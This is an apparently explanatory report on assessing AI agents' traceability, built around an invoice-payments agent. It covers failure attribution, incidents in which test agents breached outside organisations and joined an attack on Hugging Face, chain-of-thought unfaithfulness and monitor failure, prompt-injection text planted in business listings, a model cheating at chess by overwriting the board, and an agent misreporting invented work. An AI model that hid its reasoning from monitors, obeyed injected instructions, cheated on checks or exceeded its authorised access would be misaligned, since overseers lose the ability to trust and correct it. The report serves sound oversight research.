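| | Opus 5, whole log | 67.2% | 46.4% |
| | Opus 5, graph | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Hand-built system | GPT-4o, whole log | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| | Opus 5, whole log | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| | Opus 5, graph | 63.8% | 29.3% |

The improvement is large, but the automatically assembled systems never took more than ten steps. The method of Bakish and colleagues came within three steps of the right one in 84 percent of these runs, which is less impressive when the runs are so short. The hand-built system is closer to what a company would use, and the best result there is still below 30 percent, from only 58 runs.

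Some of the remaining errors arise because the records are incomplete. The logs in this collection contain what the agents wrote but not what they received, and Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21 percent of the cases a developer could not reliably find the fault from such logs. In their own collection of 220 failed runs with complete traces, a model that could search the trace identified the agent at fault in 65.9 percent of cases and the faulty step in 30.3 percent. When they removed the inputs and the information about the system's set-up, these figures dropped to 54 and 17 percent. Letting the model rerun the system from suspicious steps raised accuracy for the step only from 30.3 to 33.3 percent.

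In these tests, the model had the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, its accuracy for the step fell from 30.3 to 26.1 percent. A company investigating a complaint usually knows what the right payment would have been, so the higher figure better represents its situation.

High scores on such tests can also be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents whose failures were mostly omissions. The agent stopped early, wrote a polite message and left the task undone, much as the payments agent might thank a supplier and never pay. No single step ruins such a run, so by convention the label goes on the point where the agent gave up, usually the end. A rule that always picks the last step, whatever the run contains, was right 67 to 96 percent of the time.

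Naagarajan and Streif replayed the runs to look for a step that made success impossible, and could confirm one in only 66 of 596 failures. The rule did little better than chance on those 66. Some published methods clearly beat the rule on other test sets, but a buyer of a diagnostic tool should ask how much the tool beats the rule by, as well as how accurate it is.

The researchers also disagree about which step in a failure is decisive. Suppose one agent misreads 1,840 euros as 18,400, a checking agent fails to notice, and a third agent pays. Zhang and colleagues would choose the misreading, since correcting it would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would choose the failed check, because until then the system could still recover. Naagarajan and Streif would choose the payment, the first action that put the right result out of reach. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent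 Systems* (2026) introduces a test that allows for such differences by keeping the judgements of several annotators, who may reasonably disagree about which steps caused a failure.

Automatic diagnosis is therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for assigning blame. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures across all runs of the hand-built system. If the company finds 200 wrong payments, a model could show that most of the errors probably began with reading the invoices, but staff would still have to examine any single payment themselves.

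### What developers disclose

A company that buys an agent depends on the records its developer provides. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, based on public information as of 31 December 2025. Ten provide detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning. Six show a summary of their reasoning but no detailed records of tool use. Twelve either offer no usage monitoring or only notify customers when they reach a limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the researchers couldn't tell whether customers can monitor individual runs.

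They also looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, such as test results and known incidents, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Agents for businesses had the highest share of empty entries, at 66 percent. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with public information of all eight kinds.

An empty entry means the researchers found no public information, but the developer may have given its customers more in private. The researchers didn't test the agents, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page warns that the index may contain errors. The company with the payments agent should ask the vendor for a complete sample trace before it buys.

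Outsiders who deal with an agent have even less information about it. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers that let a website recognise their visits, while six identify themselves much as an ordinary Chrome browser does. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from. If an unsigned agent causes damage on a website, the owner's logs may not show that an agent was involved.

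### Three reconstructions from 2026

Even where records exist, people may read them late. An OpenAI agent accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of the access in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. Investigators could date the access to the day, so the delay probably came more from late checking than from gaps in the records.

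The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, came to light faster. It took place from 11 to 13 July, during a test of OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. It used message records to establish that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR was more cautious about the motive because it had to infer this from what the agents wrote. It said they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored.

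Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, in runs dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company could identify the models involved and establish that a harmful software package from one of them had run on 15 systems. If the company had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have had few records left from April to examine.

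### Logging duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on organisations that use the system and also requires them to provide human oversight.

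These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

For most high-risk systems, Article 12 specifies the purpose of the logs but not their exact contents. It doesn't mention hash chains or the inputs to tool calls. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems, is meant to fill in such details. It was still a draft in 2025, and publication of the final version is unconfirmed.

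An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices is probably not high-risk, so the company would have to set its own rules. Keeping records for six months would have covered the delays in all three incidents, but that is too short for payments, which a tax inspector may question years later.

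## How far an agent's reasoning can be seen

A log of the payments agent's actions can show that two orders matched an invoice and that the agent chose one of them, but not why it chose that one. CERT/CC's second input, Opacity and Reflexivity, measures how much of the reasoning behind such choices an observer can see. An agent is Transparent if it has "full logs and traceable reasoning", Fragmented if people can see only some of its steps, and Opaque if nobody can observe its internal process.

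CERT/CC doesn't explain the word "reflexivity", but its definition of the input mentions an "adaptation cycle". This probably means how an agent changes its behaviour in response to earlier results. For example, the payments agent might save a note that a supplier often sends duplicate invoices, and check that supplier's invoices more carefully next time. An assessor who can read the saved notes can see this happen.

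The levels are more useful if "reasoning" means the steps that a person could read and check. An assessor who took the levels literally would have to rate every agent built on a large language model as Opaque, because nobody can follow all the arithmetic inside the model.

### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm works. Its owner may keep it secret, the person looking at it may lack the technical knowledge, or it may be too complex for even an expert to follow when all of it is open to inspection.

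All three can apply to the payments agent, and they have different remedies. If the provider withholds the model's reasoning, the company can negotiate or change providers. If a clerk can't read the code that turns "1.840,00" into a number, a programmer can read it for her. But no contract or training will let anyone work out from the model's billions of internal numbers why the agent chose one order over another.

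The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know everything about the process that bears on whether to trust its result. He calls it essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of this. Opacity, like predictability, therefore depends on the observer, so the assessment should record who examined the agent and what they had access to.

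### What an assessor can read

Many current models write a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before they answer or act. What an assessor can learn from it depends on how much of it the provider hands over:

| Available to the assessor | What it allows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain of thought | Reading each written step and comparing it with the actions | Whether the text reflects what produced the behaviour |
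| Summary | Seeing the main reasons the model wrote down | What the summary left out or changed |
| Encrypted or withheld reasoning | Confirming that the model reasoned, and sometimes how much | What it wrote |
| Computation without words | Nothing by reading; researchers need access to the model's internals | Nearly everything |

The main providers don't give ordinary customers the full text of a model's reasoning. According to a November 2026 copy of OpenAI's guide for developers, customers pay for reasoning tokens and can see how many were used, but don't receive the text. They can get an encrypted version, which their software sends back so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* adds that users can see only a summary of the reasoning, and gives safety as the reason.

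Anthropic also provides either a summary or no readable reasoning, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, describes one of Anthropic's settings as returning the raw chain of thought, but Anthropic's documentation rules this out. The survey also reports that Google's Vertex AI shows the full reasoning in its web console but gives a customer's software only a cryptographic signature. If so, an assessor could read the reasoning in the console during a test, but the payments agent's software couldn't save it in the trace.

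Developers sometimes share raw chains of thought with outside evaluators, as they did with METR for a pilot risk assessment (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). A company that uses an agent to pay invoices is unlikely to get the same access, but it could run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how software can return the full chain of thought from gpt-oss, its open-weight model.

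The last row of the table applies to every model to some extent, because a model also computes a great deal between written tokens. Researchers have built experimental models that do much more of their reasoning without turning it into text. Davies and Bearman found no confirmed case of a leading commercial model that replaces written reasoning altogether, but they warn that developers have a reason to adopt such designs because they could be more efficient.

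Suppose that the payments agent runs on a rented model and that the company keeps only the summaries.

### Testing whether written reasoning is faithful

A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it states the factors that produced the behaviour. An assessor can't check this by reading it, because a false explanation may sound as sensible as a true one. Researchers therefore introduce a factor themselves and see whether the model mentions it. With invented numbers, the test could go like this for the payments agent:

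1. The assessor picks an invoice that fits two open orders equally well and gives it to the agent 20 times. The agent chooses order 4417 in 3 runs.
2. The assessor adds a line to the supplier's email, "Your colleague thinks this belongs to order 4417", and repeats the 20 runs. The agent now chooses order 4417 in 15.
3. The assessor reads the summaries of those 15 runs. Six of them mention the colleague's opinion.

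The agent mentioned the added line in 6 of the 15 runs, or 40 percent. But it would probably have chosen order 4417 in about 3 of the 15 anyway, so the line changed its choice in only about 12. If all 3 of those runs mention the line, the score is 3 out of 12, and if none do, it is 6 out of 12. The assessor can therefore say only that the agent discloses the line's influence in between 25 and 50 percent of the runs where the line changed its choice.

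Anthropic used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer in the question's metadata. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both mentioned it less often when the questions were harder.

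Results vary a lot with the hint and the model. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports a score of 81.7 percent for the reasoning model QwQ 32B when the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, compared with 43.9 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B, a model without special training in reasoning. In 67 to 76 percent of cases, the models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint. Earlier studies had counted these cases as faithful, but many models also failed to mention the hint in them. That omission is less serious, since a hint that didn't change the answer may not have been part of the reasoning.

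*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test because a model's computation may not divide neatly into steps that can be written down, so a chain of thought can omit something without being false. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a lie, but it matters less to the finance staff, who want to know whether a supplier's remark can redirect a payment without appearing in the summary.

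The test also stops working when models ignore the hints. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used them much less than earlier models did, and in some settings hardly at all, which left few cases to count. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that such tests are obsolete. An assessor can find out whether the test works for a particular agent by running step 2 and checking whether the agent's choices change.

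*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models without hints, by looking for contradictions in their answers to ordinary questions. A model asked whether invoice A is older than invoice B, and separately whether B is older than A, can't correctly answer yes both times. When a model does so and gives a different plausible argument each time, the arguments probably didn't produce the answers. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others on such questions, but not entirely faithful.

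Another approach is to change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments from 2023 in which researchers cut the text short or inserted errors, and models could still reach the correct answer. The written steps can't have been essential in those cases. Davies and Bearman also recommend rewording the text without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording carried information that an ordinary reader would miss. They want developers to publish results from several such tests, because each one detects a different kind of unfaithfulness.

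### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

A model can take a simple hint, such as a professor's opinion, into account without mentioning it in writing. But a person who has to multiply two long numbers will probably need paper, and the paper will show how they did it. In August 2025, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* tested whether the same is true of models.

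METR adapted the hint tests that Anthropic had published with its models. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, so that a model couldn't easily guess them, and kept only problems that the model had got wrong in all of ten attempts without help. It also wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. Some gave the answer away, while others hid it behind a calculation or a puzzle in an email. METR measured a hint's difficulty by how much probability the model gave to the right answer when it had to respond without a chain of thought. All three of the hints that METR had copied from Anthropic's tests were trivial by this measure.

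METR tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without a chain of thought, it found only three in which a model might have both hidden its steps and failed to mention the clue. These three could have been labelling errors.

METR counted something different, so its result doesn't refute Anthropic's. In one of METR's illustrations, the clue is the sum 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, adds 7 and answers 23. This would be unfaithful by Anthropic's standard, since the model gave a false source for the sum. It passes METR's more relaxed standard because the model wrote out the calculation. By the stricter standard, the models weren't reliably faithful even with complex clues.

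METR also tested whether a second model could detect from the chain of thought that the first had used a clue. METR gave the second model the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It correctly identified 99.3 percent of the runs with a clue and 96.2 percent of those without one. Its detection rate was still about 99 percent for trivial clues, which the first model often didn't mention. Presumably a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when the written work doesn't lead to it.

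These rates are less satisfactory in a finance department, where most runs involve nothing improper. Suppose an improper remark influences 5 out of 1,000 invoices, and the detector works as well as it did for METR. It would flag all or nearly all of those 5, but also about 38 of the other 995. Staff could check these roughly 43 invoices, but they would need to understand that most of the warnings are false and still keep checking them.

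The experiment also differs from ordinary work. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues in more than 85 percent of runs, so METR used what it calls a "rather unnatural prompt" to make the models rely on them. Most of the payments agent's decisions, such as choosing between two orders, are easy and need no long calculation, so its written reasoning is least dependable for the kind of influence the company worries about. Davies and Bearman add that leading models can do more and more without a chain of thought, which would make more tasks easy in this sense.

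### Monitorability

METR's second model did what researchers call monitoring. An agent's monitorability is how well an observer, human or machine, can detect a property of its behaviour from its chain of thought. This is related to faithfulness but not the same. The model that credited a dream was unfaithful, yet an observer could see what it was doing. Conversely, *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews research in which models seemed faithful but were hard to monitor because their reasoning left out key factors.

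OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of measurements based on three kinds of test. The first changes something in the task, for example by planting a hint, and checks whether a monitor can recognise the effect in the reasoning. The second checks whether a monitor can tell how the agent got its result, for instance whether the payments agent searched for the order or assumed that it existed. The third checks whether a monitor can recognise a property of the result, such as a double payment.

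Most of the models OpenAI tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors did better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only the actions, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computing. A company that processes a few hundred invoices a day might find the extra computing worthwhile.

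*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure that needs no planted hints. A language model rates each chain of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same result). "The invoice matches order 4417, so pay 1,840 euros" is legible, but if order 4452 also matched, its coverage is poor because a reader couldn't tell why the agent chose order 4417. Several leading models scored highly on both. The ratings can't establish faithfulness, though, since an invented explanation can be clear and complete.

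*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites newer results from a test called MonitorBench that fit METR's explanation. Monitors had more trouble when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps leading to it.

Monitorability can also get worse from one model to the next. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), co-written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called it a "new and fragile opportunity". In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than its predecessors. Google DeepMind has also described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its chain of thought is still legible.

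Davies and Bearman list five conditions that monitoring a model's reasoning depends on. The model must need its chain of thought for complex reasoning, the text must be readable, it must be faithful, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the reasoning must add something beyond what watching the actions shows. They checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about each condition. All three developers report fully on the last one and only partly on the other four. The developers use different tests and definitions, so a buyer can't rank their models by comparing the published scores. Most of the scores come from the developers' private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

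### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal numbers directly, which might reveal reasoning that the model never writes down. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a method for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and applied it to Anthropic's Claude models.

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and after each layer its state is a long list of numbers. The researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens, translates such a list into words. They first measured how a small change in the numbers at a given layer affects the numbers in the final layer, both for the current token and for later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts, which gave them one table of numbers, J, for each layer. The lens then works like this:

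lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is the state at the chosen layer, and multiplying it by J estimates its effect on the final layer. The function norm rescales the result. W is the table the model normally uses to turn its final state into a score for every token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are words the model is disposed to produce, now or later, even if it never does. Averaging over many texts separates what a state generally inclines the model to say from what the model happens to say in one text.

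In one example, the lens showed the model recognising suspicious search results as a prompt injection, which is text written to hijack an AI system. If the payments agent read a doctored invoice, similar words might appear in the lens even if the agent reported nothing unusual in its summary.

Such words could be a side effect that doesn't influence what the model does, so the researchers also removed some of the representations to see whether its behaviour changed. They had trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain, whenever somebody interrupted it with a question, which ethical principles applied to its task. After this training, the model was also more honest when nobody interrupted it. In a test where an agent had invented a software bug and then had to report on its work, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers removed the representations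 of words such as "honestly" and "truth", the score rose to 0.22. In a second test, on deception, removing them undid only part of the improvement. The words in the lens therefore seem to affect the model's behaviour, though they don't account for all of it.

An assessor still couldn't use the lens to certify that an agent had no hidden reasons. It detects only concepts with single-token names, and it shows words without the relations between them. "Supplier", "account" and "changed" might mean that the supplier changed its account or that somebody else did. At some points the researchers can't make sense of the words. More seriously, well-practised computations can bypass the representations that the lens reads. A model can track the length of a line of text and break it at the right place without any sign of this in the lens, and a harmful habit might be just as invisible. Gurnee and colleagues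 therefore recommend using the method alongside other checks and do not claim it is sufficient for monitoring.

A more basic problem is that the company can't use the lens without the model's internal numbers, which its provider doesn't supply. It could apply the lens to an open-weight model with a specialist's help, but that would cover only the model, not the rest of the agent. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey by Raza, Radwan and colleagues, found significant gaps in methods for interpreting how agents use tools and memory and how several agents work together.

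### What the top level should require

An agent could meet the draft's description of Transparent even if its written reasoning misled everyone who read it. Suppose the company stores every action and the full chain of thought. The agent chooses order 4417 because of a supplier's remark, but its chain of thought gives the delivery date as the reason. An auditor could trace every step from the invoice to the payment and would still find the wrong reason for the choice.

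An assessor could easily accept such a record, since researchers make the same assumption. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. The draft doesn't mention faithfulness, so the company should add it to its own rules:

- Transparent: the company keeps complete logs, the full chain of thought and any notes the agent saves. In tests with planted remarks on its own invoices, the reasoning mentions the remark in at least nine out of ten runs where it changed the result.
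- Fragmented: the company can follow the agent's actions, but the reasoning is missing, summarised or has failed the test.
- Opaque: the company can see only what went in and what came out.

A company with more at stake could set the pass mark higher than nine out of ten. Passing would still show only that the agent tends to admit the kinds of influence the assessor thought to plant.

The payments agent is Fragmented. Its trace shows the searches, the orders they returned and the payments, so it is better than a black box. But the company has only summaries of the reasoning, and in the invented test the colleague's opinion appeared in the summaries of only 6 of 15 runs. For the other nine, the company can't tell whether the model never wrote the opinion down or the summary left it out.

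If the provider stopped returning summaries and the company kept only encrypted reasoning, the level would still be Fragmented, because the actions would remain visible. But investigators would have less evidence, so the assessor should record which kind of reasoning the company keeps as well as the level. Moving to an open-weight model would give the company the full reasoning text and let it repeat the test on that text instead of a summary, but the agent would become Transparent only if it passed.

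## Finding out what influenced an agent

When the assessor added a colleague's supposed opinion to a supplier's email, the payments agent chose order 4417 in 15 of 20 runs, up from 3. The company had never told the agent to follow such remarks. Remarks in emails are only one kind of external influence.

### Routes of influence

The remark is in the trace of all 20 runs, including the five in which the agent chose another order. An investigator who reads those traces learns that the agent received the remark, but not whether it made a difference. The assessor therefore has two questions to ask about each route:

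| Route | Example | Does an ordinary trace show the content? | Does it show the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved document | An invoice contains the words "pre-approved" | Yes, if it holds the text and not just a link | No |
| Tool description | The bank's software describes instant transfers as "recommended" | Often not | No |
| Tool result | The database lists an order as open | Yes | Only for copied values |
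| Stored memory | A note says that a supplier is reliable | The note, but often not where it came from | No |
| Another agent | A reading agent passes on the wrong amount | The message, but not always what lay behind it | Only for copied values |
| Order and wording of options | Order 4417 appears above order 4452 | Yes, if it keeps the list as the agent received it | No |
| Training data | The provider trained the model on another model's output | No | No |

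Copied values are the easiest influence to follow. If the account number in a payment appears nowhere in the trace except in a supplier's email, it almost certainly came from that email. A remark that makes the agent less careful is harder to identify, because it leaves no copied value to match and the agent doesn't reliably mention it in its written reasoning.

An agent relies on a tool's description to know what the tool does and when to use it. The tool's maker can change the description without changing the tool. If a change led an agent to make more instant transfers, for example, the log would show the transfers but not the reason for them. The company using the agent should therefore keep a dated copy of every version of the description.

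Influence through stored memory is harder to trace because the cause and the effect can be in different runs. Suppose a supplier writes in March that its invoices need no further checks, and the agent saves this as a note. In June, an investigator finds the agent relying on the note, which is in the agent's own words and gives no sign that the claim came from the supplier.

### Changing one input at a time

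To measure an effect, the assessor needs to know what the agent would have done without the influence. This calls for a counterfactual test, which compares runs that differ in only one respect. Suppose the company wants to know whether the line "urgent, pre-approved" makes the agent careless:

1. The assessor collects 200 old invoices whose amounts are slightly higher than the matching orders. Under the company's rules, the agent should query all of them. The assessor decides in advance to count how many it pays instead.
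2. The assessor makes two copies of each email and adds the line to one of them. Everything else stays the same, including the model version, its settings and the order database.
3. The agent handles all 400 emails in random order. The assessor restores the systems before each run.
4. The assessor compares the two results for each invoice.

The invented results are:

| | Paid without the line | Queried without the line | Total |
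|---|---|---|---|
| Paid with the line | 16 | 30 | 46 |
| Queried with the line | 8 | 146 | 154 |
| Total | 24 | 176 | 200 |

The agent wrongly paid 12 percent of the invoices without the line and 23 percent with it, a difference of 11 percentage points. Some of this could be chance, so the assessor should also give an interval. For paired results like these, an approximate 95 percent interval is

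d ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where d is the difference, b and c are the numbers of invoices that the agent paid only with the line (30) and only without it (8), and n is the number of pairs (200). This gives a range of about 5 to 17 points. The line clearly has an effect, though its size is uncertain. If the assessor had used 200 different invoices for each half of the test, the same rates would have given a wider range, from about 4 to 18 points.

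The eight invoices that the agent paid only without the line probably reflect its ordinary variation, and some of the 30 probably do too. The test therefore supports the claim that the line leads to more wrong payments, but not the claim that it caused any particular one.

A small test can also miss a real effect. If the agent had paid 30 instead of 46 invoices with the line, the difference would have been 3 points, and 200 pairs might have been too few to distinguish that from chance. The assessor should then report the interval instead of saying that the line has no influence.

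It also helps to include a third copy of each email with a harmless line of similar length. If this raises the payment rate just as much, the agent is reacting to the presence of an extra line rather than to its content.

### Position, labels and wording

Researchers have used this method most thoroughly on shopping agents, because researchers can change everything on a mock shop's pages. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy something for a customer with no stated preferences from a page showing eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, they created 500 versions of the page with random positions, labels, prices, ratings and review counts. Because the positions and labels were random, product quality can't explain their effects on what the agents bought.

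All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the leftmost column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. The researchers estimated that if Claude chose a product 4.5 percent of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row.

To separate the effects, they fitted a model that gives each product a score U. The agent's chance of choosing a product is that product's e^U divided by the sum of e^U over all eight products. A label that adds b to a product's score therefore multiplies its odds by e^b. For Claude, the label "Overall Pick" added 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.89. A product with a 10 percent chance has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The label raises those odds to 0.321, a chance of 24.3 percent.

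| Label on a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Position also mattered when the agents received a plain list of products with no page layout, so the cause isn't just how they read images. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's bias switched from the bottom row to the top.

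Allouah and colleagues also tested wording. They ran 200 trials, had another model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, and repeated the trials with the same product positions. In 18 of the 24 combinations of model and category, the product's share didn't change significantly. In the other six it rose sharply, by as much as 23.6 percentage points for a phone cover. Chance alone would produce about one significant result at the usual threshold, so most of the six gains are probably real.

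The payments agent faces a similar choice when two orders match an invoice. If the database always lists the newest order first, the assessor can't tell whether the agent prefers the newest order or the first one listed. Shuffling the list would let the assessor tell which.

The rate at which an agent chooses an option is also a poor measure of how strongly something influences it. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, gave agents pairs of closely matched products and added a sentence to one description in each pair. At equal prices, GPT-4o nearly always chose the product with the extra sentence, whether that sentence stated a neutral fact or claimed that over 10,000 customers had chosen this best-seller. The researchers then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The neutral sentence offset a price increase of about 2 percent, and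 the best-seller claim offset an increase of about 13 percent.

An assessor could do the same with the payments agent by increasing the gap between invoice and order until the agent pays only half of the invoices. If that happens at a gap of 2 percent without the "pre-approved" line and 6 percent with it, the company knows how much more overcharging the agent will accept because of the line.

Averages can also mislead in the opposite direction. One small model in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B, chose whichever product came first in about 97 percent of trials. Since each product came first half the time, the model's average was close to 50 percent, which looks like indifference. The assessor should therefore report the results for each position as well as the average. Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials, but they used only six pairs of products in each of two categories and tested mostly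 older models, so their method is more useful to an assessor than their exact percentages.

### Agents that deal with other agents

An agent that negotiates with other agents is also influenced by when they reply. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for one of their offers. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

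The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market. They hardly ever accepted the third. The least biased result came from GPT-4.1 choosing contractors, with 60 percent for the first offer and 13.3 percent for the third. Taking the first acceptable offer can be reasonable, but an agent that pays before the other offers arrive can't compare them. Position in the search results mattered much less for the leading models, which chose almost evenly among three identical businesses.

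Longer lists of search results also led to worse purchases. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' gain (the value of a suitable order minus the price they paid) fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Irrelevant results can therefore influence an agent even if nobody put them there for that purpose. If the payments agent's search returns 100 orders when only two could match, the assessor should test the agent with a shorter list.

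Bansal and colleagues also gave some businesses dishonest descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews and text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this. The false instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. Resistance to a fixed set of texts is encouraging, but it doesn't show that an agent would resist someone who kept trying new ones.

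### Traits passed on through training data

Training data can influence an agent without appearing in any trace. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an especially strange case, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how the experiment works:

1. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats. They then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
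2. They delete every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Reading the training data wouldn't reveal the cause, because it contains only numbers. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the filter in the original number experiments removed 23 to 38 percent of the data, but the trained model still acquired the trait. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the training data was code or written reasoning.

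Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how the student picks up the trait. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its internal state in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. The student learns to write similar numbers by shifting its own state in the same direction, which in that model also represents a love of cats. When the researchers undid this shift in the student, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared. Other models represent cats differently, which would explain why the trait generally doesn't pass between models with different origins.

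The effect may be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small add-on to the model, a method called LoRA, and not when they trained all of the model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9 percent when it had none. The untrained model named them in 8.9 percent.

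Work on newer models suggests that they can pass on more than a preference for particular animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a Qwen3.6 model cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the board position, and then trained a student model on lists of numbers the cheating model had written. The student tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the untrained model. Students of non-cheating teachers tried to cheat in at most 7.3 percent of games, so training on numbers doesn't by itself explain the result.

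In the chess experiment, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the finished text. But text alone was enough in another test by Dubiński and colleagues, in which a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent after it trained on unrelated answers from a model that was good at the task. All the students used LoRA, so the study doesn't contradict the finding that full training removes the effect.

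The company with the payments agent can't run a counterfactual test for this route, because the test needs a second model trained the same way but without the suspect data, and only the developer could make one. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify such traits from the LoRA add-on without the training data, but a company that rents its model doesn't have the add-on either. It can ask the provider whether it trained the model on another model's output, and whether the two models share an origin.

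### Labelling data by its source

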